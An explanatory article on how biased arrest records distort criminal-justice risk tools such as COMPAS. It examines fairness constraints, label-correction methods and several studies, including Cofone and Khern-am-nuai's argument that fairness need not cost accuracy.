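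Wang, Liu and Levy developed a method of this kind that corrects both the loss and the fairness constraint when label error rates differ between groups. They also found that a parity constraint that ignores these differences can make a model both less accurate and less fair, according to a summary in *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025).

The bottom row of the table is an example. To match the inflated false positive rate in the lightly policed group, the model flags 172 of the 560 non-offenders in the heavily policed group. It flags only 80 of the 560 in the lightly policed group. Without the constraint on false positives, it would have flagged 80 in each. Errors in the lightly policed group's labels therefore cause the model to flag 92 more non-offenders in the heavily policed group, whose own labels are perfectly accurate.

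Fogliato and colleagues tried correcting for unequal detection when they tested COMPAS for calibration, using separate detection rates for Black and White defendants. COMPAS still passed. But the rates were the unreliable estimates from arrest data described earlier, so the result is weak evidence that COMPAS is calibrated for offending.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes a looser constraint than exact equality between groups. The developer decides how harmful each type of error is, then minimises the total harm while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small margin of each other, such as five percentage points. This is easier to achieve than exact equality, and the developer must state how many false alarms are as harmful as one missed offender.

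This limit is sensible because missed arrests generally distort false negative rates less than false positive rates. The tolerance allows for detection that varies within a group. But the total being minimised still includes recorded false positives, so it rises whenever the model flags an offender whom the police missed. This tends to make the model flag fewer people in the group with more undetected offenders.

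### Changing the labels

Some methods rewrite labels that look wrong before training. An early version, known as "massaging", changed some bad outcomes to good ones in the disadvantaged group. Sulaiman and Roy present a more elaborate method, which they call Graph-based Fairness-aware Label Correction. It gives each label a score based on three things:

- how uncertain a first model is about the person (weight 0.2)
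- how far the label disagrees with those of the ten most similar people (weight 0.6)
- how much changing it would bring the groups' rates together (weight 0.2).

A separate rule, taken from an earlier method called Fair-OBNC, sets the number of labels to change. If a group's recorded rate is more than 5% above or below the overall rate, the method changes enough labels to bring it within that limit. For two groups of 1,000 with recorded rates of 30% and 20%, the overall rate is 25% and the limits are 23.75% and 26.25%. The method would remove 38 arrest labels from the first group and add 38 to the second.

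Suppose 40% of each group actually offended. All 300 arrests in the first group were correct, so the method made the groups' rates nearly equal partly by turning 38 correct labels into errors. Even if every label it changed in the second group belonged to a real offender, 162 of the 200 unarrested offenders there would still have the wrong label.

Comparing people's labels with those of similar people in the data can also miss errors that they share. If officers rarely patrol a district, most drug users there have no arrest on record, and neither do the people most like them, so their labels match and look reliable. The method is better suited to isolated mistakes, such as clerical errors, than to police repeatedly missing the same kind of person.

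Sulaiman and Roy tested their method on a dataset of one million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. They shuffled the applicants' ages so that fraud had no relation to age, then added errors to the labels of one age group. When they added errors at a rate of 20%, a model trained on labels corrected by their method had an AUC of 0.80 on accurate test data, compared with 0.75 for Fair-OBNC. At 5%, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81.

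The gain is less certain than it looks, because the Fair-OBNC figures are averages over 50 randomly chosen settings, while the new method used one fixed setting. Shuffling the ages also made the groups' real fraud rates equal, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption was true. Because so few applications were fraudulent, errors added to both labels would mostly have marked honest applicants as fraudsters, whereas police data record offenders as non-offenders when officers miss offences.

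A method by Tjandra and Wiens, which Sulaiman and Roy also describe, relies less on assumptions of this kind. In healthcare, an expert checks the labels of a small set of patients against their medical charts, and the model learns from that set which labels tend to be wrong. Experts have no comparable record for checking whether a person who was not arrested had sold drugs.

### Two fairness algorithms on the COMPAS data

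Fogliato and colleagues tested how well two existing corrections work if some White offenders in the COMPAS data were never rearrested. The first trains a support vector machine to make the true positive rates roughly equal, and the second adjusts a logistic regression's predictions after training for the same purpose. The researchers compared both with an ordinary logistic regression and the COMPAS scores, setting thresholds so that each flagged about 30% of defendants.

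Even if 20% of White defendants had offended without a new arrest, the ordinary regression and COMPAS could not have had equal error rates for Black and White defendants, no matter which defendants these hidden offenders were. The two corrected models could have had equal error rates if more than 8% of White defendants were hidden offenders, which is below the 12% at which Black and White defendants would have offended equally often. At 12%, the support vector machine would have had nearly equal error rates and positive predictive values if it had flagged a third of the hidden offenders.

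That is a realistic share for a model that flags 30% of everyone, so the result gives some support to requiring equal true positive rates. But it shows only that the corrected models could be fair to innocent defendants, under one of many possible arrangements of hidden offenders. It also depends on the assumption that the police missed no Black offenders, which would be hard to defend if the label covered mainly robbery and assault.

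### When a model reverses police bias

A correction can also push in the wrong direction if the developer misjudges how police bias entered the data. The model by Rambachan and Roth shows how this can happen. An officer gains 1 from finding contraband, pays a cost c for each search, and gets an extra benefit τ from searching a Black pedestrian. The officer therefore searches when:

chance of contraband ≥ c − τ (for a Black pedestrian)

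chance of contraband ≥ c (for a White pedestrian)

As τ grows, the officer searches Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion. What a model learns from these searches depends on its label and on whose records it uses. The table applies their three cases to the earlier example, in which 7.5% of each group carried contraband, and officers searched every Black pedestrian but only the 10% of White pedestrians who behaved suspiciously.

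| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for White pedestrians | Prediction for Black pedestrians | As officers become more biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband found | Only those searched | 30% | 7.5% | Black pedestrians' predicted risk falls |
| The decision to search | Everyone | 10% | 100% | Black pedestrians' predicted risk rises |
| Contraband found, counting anyone not searched as carrying nothing | Everyone | 3% | 7.5% | Black pedestrians' predicted risk rises |

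Rambachan and Roth say that a model "inherits" the bias in the second and third cases and "reverses" it in the first. A developer who assumed that biased searches always inflate Black people's scores might lower those scores in all three cases. In the first case, Black pedestrians' scores are already correct, and White pedestrians' scores are too high.

They checked this with records of stops in New York from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the stops in which officers searched someone, discarded the results of some searches to imitate different degrees of bias, and trained logistic regressions on what was left. As the simulated officers became more biased, fewer Black people fell in the top half of predicted risk when the model used only searched people, while more did under the other two approaches.

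Leaving race out of the model makes the effect of biased searches harder to predict. If other inputs reveal a person's race almost perfectly, the effect is the same as when race is included. If they reveal it only partly, more biased searches can change the predictions for White people more than those for Black people, depending on which group the additional people searched resemble.

Lending decisions are an example of the second row. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes a study in which Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model to predict which mortgage applications American lenders approved. Approval is a human decision, so any bias in past approvals would pass to the model.

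Rearrest for drug possession resembles the third row, but a pretrial tool can also have a bias in the opposite direction. If judges release only the safest-looking Black defendants but a wider range of White ones, the Black defendants in the data will be safer than their records suggest, and the model will underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general. Heavier drug enforcement, however, raises Black defendants' recorded rearrest rate. The two biases could partly cancel out, so correcting only one could make the scores less accurate.

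Police bias can make a model's risk scores for robbery too low. If detectives put little effort into robberies of Black victims, a model trained on arrests underestimates the risk posed by the people who commit them.

### Must fairness on COMPAS cost accuracy?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute the common view that making risk scores fairer leads to more crime. Critics of fairness constraints measure this harm by how much less accurately the scores predict rearrest. But if rearrest is a racially biased measure of offending, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue, a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. A fairness constraint does not reduce public safety if it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrest data.

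This argument is logically sound, but its conclusion depends on how biased the arrest data are. In the example with two age groups, requiring equal true positive rates lowered recorded accuracy by four points and raised true accuracy by twelve. With the same records and constraint, true accuracy could instead have fallen by four points. The paper acknowledges that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

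Their main evidence comes from COMPAS scores. Using three kinds of statistical method that compare Black people with otherwise similar people, they estimate that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%. They calculate a disparate impact ratio of 0.48 in the original data, which means that COMPAS rated Black people high risk 2.07 times as often as others. When they trained a logistic regression on the data, the ratio in its predictions fell to 0.38, or 2.66 times as often. They take this as evidence that ordinary AI models worsen the bias in their training data.

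These figures describe the scores that COMPAS gave, not arrests or offences. A gap in scores could come from unequal detection, a real difference in offending, or a difference in some characteristic the comparison left out. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say their estimates control for criminal history, but the variables they list, which include age, sex, marital status and custody status, contain no measure of it. Leaving out past arrests could account for much of the gap, though Chouldechova still found a sizeable gap after adjusting for prior offences.

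The same methods gave married people scores 31% to 33% lower than those of similar unmarried people. Married people might offend less, or the police might catch them less often. Comparing scores can't distinguish these explanations, for marriage or for race. To detect label bias, a researcher needs a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai note that their estimate is close to an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention found by other researchers, and they treat this as a strong indication that their estimate reflects biased arrests. But detention rates reflect what judges decide after an arrest, so the similarity is weak evidence about whom the police failed to arrest.

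The drop from 0.48 to 0.38 doesn't require a biased label either. Suppose COMPAS rated 55% of young Black men and 45% of young White men high risk. A model that gives each person the most likely rating for their group would rate all of the Black men high risk and none of the White men. The gap would grow from 10 points to 100, even if every original rating had been correct. The experiment measures how a model exaggerates differences when it copies COMPAS's ratings, but doesn't compare those ratings with offending.

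The ratios also look more extreme than they would under the usual "80% rule". This rule of thumb from American employment law compares how often groups receive the favourable outcome, which here is a low-risk rating. If COMPAS rated 25% of Black people and 12% of others high risk, the ratio of high-risk ratings would be 0.48, but the ratio of low-risk ratings would be 75% to 88%, or 0.85, which passes the rule.

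### What the constraints did to the predictions

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained models under two fairness constraints and compared the models' predictions with recorded rearrests within two years. The table is calculated from their results for 1,244 defendants, of whom 441 were rearrested and 803 were not.

| | Black defendants rated high risk | Others rated high risk | High risk, new arrest | High risk, no new arrest | Accuracy |
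|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before demographic parity | 35% | 13% | 210 | 90 | 74% |
| After demographic parity | 2% | 1% | 20 | 3 | 66% |
| Before equalized odds | 48% | 22% | 290 | 141 | 77% |
| After equalized odds | 25% | 10% | 180 | 39 | 76% |

The model with demographic parity achieved equality by rating almost everyone low risk, so it would give a court little help in telling defendants apart. Its accuracy was 66%, compared with 65% for rating every defendant low risk.

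Before the constraint, the model flagged 155 Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, and afterwards it flagged 12. Unequal detection of offences can't justify this change. If the police missed many White offenders, more White defendants offended than the records show, but that doesn't invalidate the Black defendants' arrests. Those arrests would be errors only if the police had arrested people who did nothing.

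The paper's argument that violent crime matters most is stronger here. If most of the missed arrests were for minor offences, releasing those defendants may have done the public little harm. The results don't separate rearrests for violent crime from others, so we can't tell how many of the 190 additional missed arrests mattered for safety.

The equalized odds results support the authors' argument more strongly. False alarms fell from 141 to 39, and accuracy in predicting rearrest fell by less than one percentage point. However, the model also flagged 110 fewer people who had a new arrest. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a court weighs unnecessary detention against missed offences, and on which offences the model missed.

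Even so, this model's error rates were unequal when measured against rearrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, it flagged 7.5% of Black defendants and 2.7% of others. The gap in percentage points was much smaller than before, but the ratio was slightly larger. One likely reason is that the developers trained the models on COMPAS's ratings, so equalising errors against those ratings didn't equalise them against arrests. Neither comparison measures errors against actual offending.

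The article also makes an argument that does not depend on assumptions about hidden offences. Computer scientists have found that many models can predict the same label about equally well while treating groups differently. A developer who searches among them can sometimes reduce a disparity with almost no loss of accuracy, even by the critics' own measure. Developers therefore have good reason to look for alternatives before accepting that a trade-off exists.

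### Do Black and White Americans offend equally often?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. National surveys of drug use are largely consistent with this claim, but victim surveys of violence are not. In the 2024 survey described earlier, the share of violent incidents in which victims described the offender as Black was more than twice the Black share of the population.

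The authors cite research in which the racial difference in violence disappears after adjusting for poverty, neighbourhood crime and similar conditions. This finding may be right, and it is very important for explaining violence, but it is compatible with the victim surveys. If Black people more often live in conditions that lead to violence, their overall rate can be higher even though race itself makes no difference. A fairness measure that compares whole groups depends on the overall rates, whatever caused them.

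They also cite a review of earlier studies that found police more likely to arrest Black suspects than White ones. That finding concerns people the police had already identified, while the 16-state study included many cases that never led to an arrest, so the finding is compatible with that study's lower arrest rates for Black offenders.

Victim surveys can't establish reoffending rates for defendants in Broward County, because they cover the general population and count incidents, so a few frequent offenders can have a large effect on the results. Among people who have already been arrested, Black and White defendants might reoffend equally often even if offending rates in the population differ. Assuming equal offending is therefore reasonable for some drug labels but much riskier for violent ones, and a fairness constraint that relies on this assumption needs separate evidence for each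 type of label.

### Remedies outside the model

One option is to predict an outcome that the police record more evenly. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest leaving drug arrests out of recidivism data because they are so racially skewed. Missed court hearings and arrests for violent crimes are the other main candidates. Each choice changes what the tool predicts, so it makes sense only if the new outcome is relevant to the decision.

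Another approach is to measure offending independently for a sample of the people the tool scores. In the opening example, interviewers would need to find out whether 40% or 26.7% of the second group had offended. A random sample of 200 people would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, small enough to tell the two rates apart. But if a quarter of the offenders denied what they had done, a true rate of 40% would appear as 30%, and the interviewers could no longer tell which rate was correct. False denials are therefore a bigger obstacle than sample size, especially if one group has more reason to distrust the interviewer.

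Without such measurements, an evaluator can report results under several assumed detection rates. The table does this for the tool in the earlier two-group example. The tool rated 360 of the 1,000 people in each group high risk. They included 180 of the 300 people with an arrest in the first group and 120 of the 200 in the second. Each row fits these records exactly, assuming that the police are equally likely to catch every offender within a group and never arrest an innocent person.

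| Assumed detection rates | Offending rates | True positive predictive values | True false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 50% | 40% and 40% | 67% and 67% | 20% and 20% |
| 75% and 75% | 40% and 27% | 67% and 44% | 20% and 27% |
| 60% and 80% | 50% and 25% | 83% and 42% | 12% and 28% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups in the first row, but in the last row it flags more than twice as large a share of non-offenders in the second group as in the first. The true positive rate is 60% for both groups in every row. A court that saw only one row might order a correction that would be harmful if another row's detection rate were the true one. If surveys or local studies ruled out some of the detection rates, the evaluator could drop those rows and say why.

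Some problems remain even when the scores are fair. Research by Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, found that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. Using a tool can also distort the label it is meant to predict. Chicago's police department had a list meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and it predicted arrest instead.

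A court can also decide not to use a risk assessment tool, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that their results could support this for criminal justice as a whole. The benefits a court would give up are not guaranteed, since missed hearings and pretrial crime both increased after Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. But judges without a tool still see a defendant's arrest record, which is missing the same offences, and their predictions from it are harder to test than a tool's.

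Courts could instead reduce the consequences of a prediction. Wu and colleagues recommend basing decisions on need. For example, a court might remind everyone of their hearing and offer transport to those who lack it. If a biased score leads the court to offer someone a bus ticket they didn't need, that does far less harm than a night in jail.
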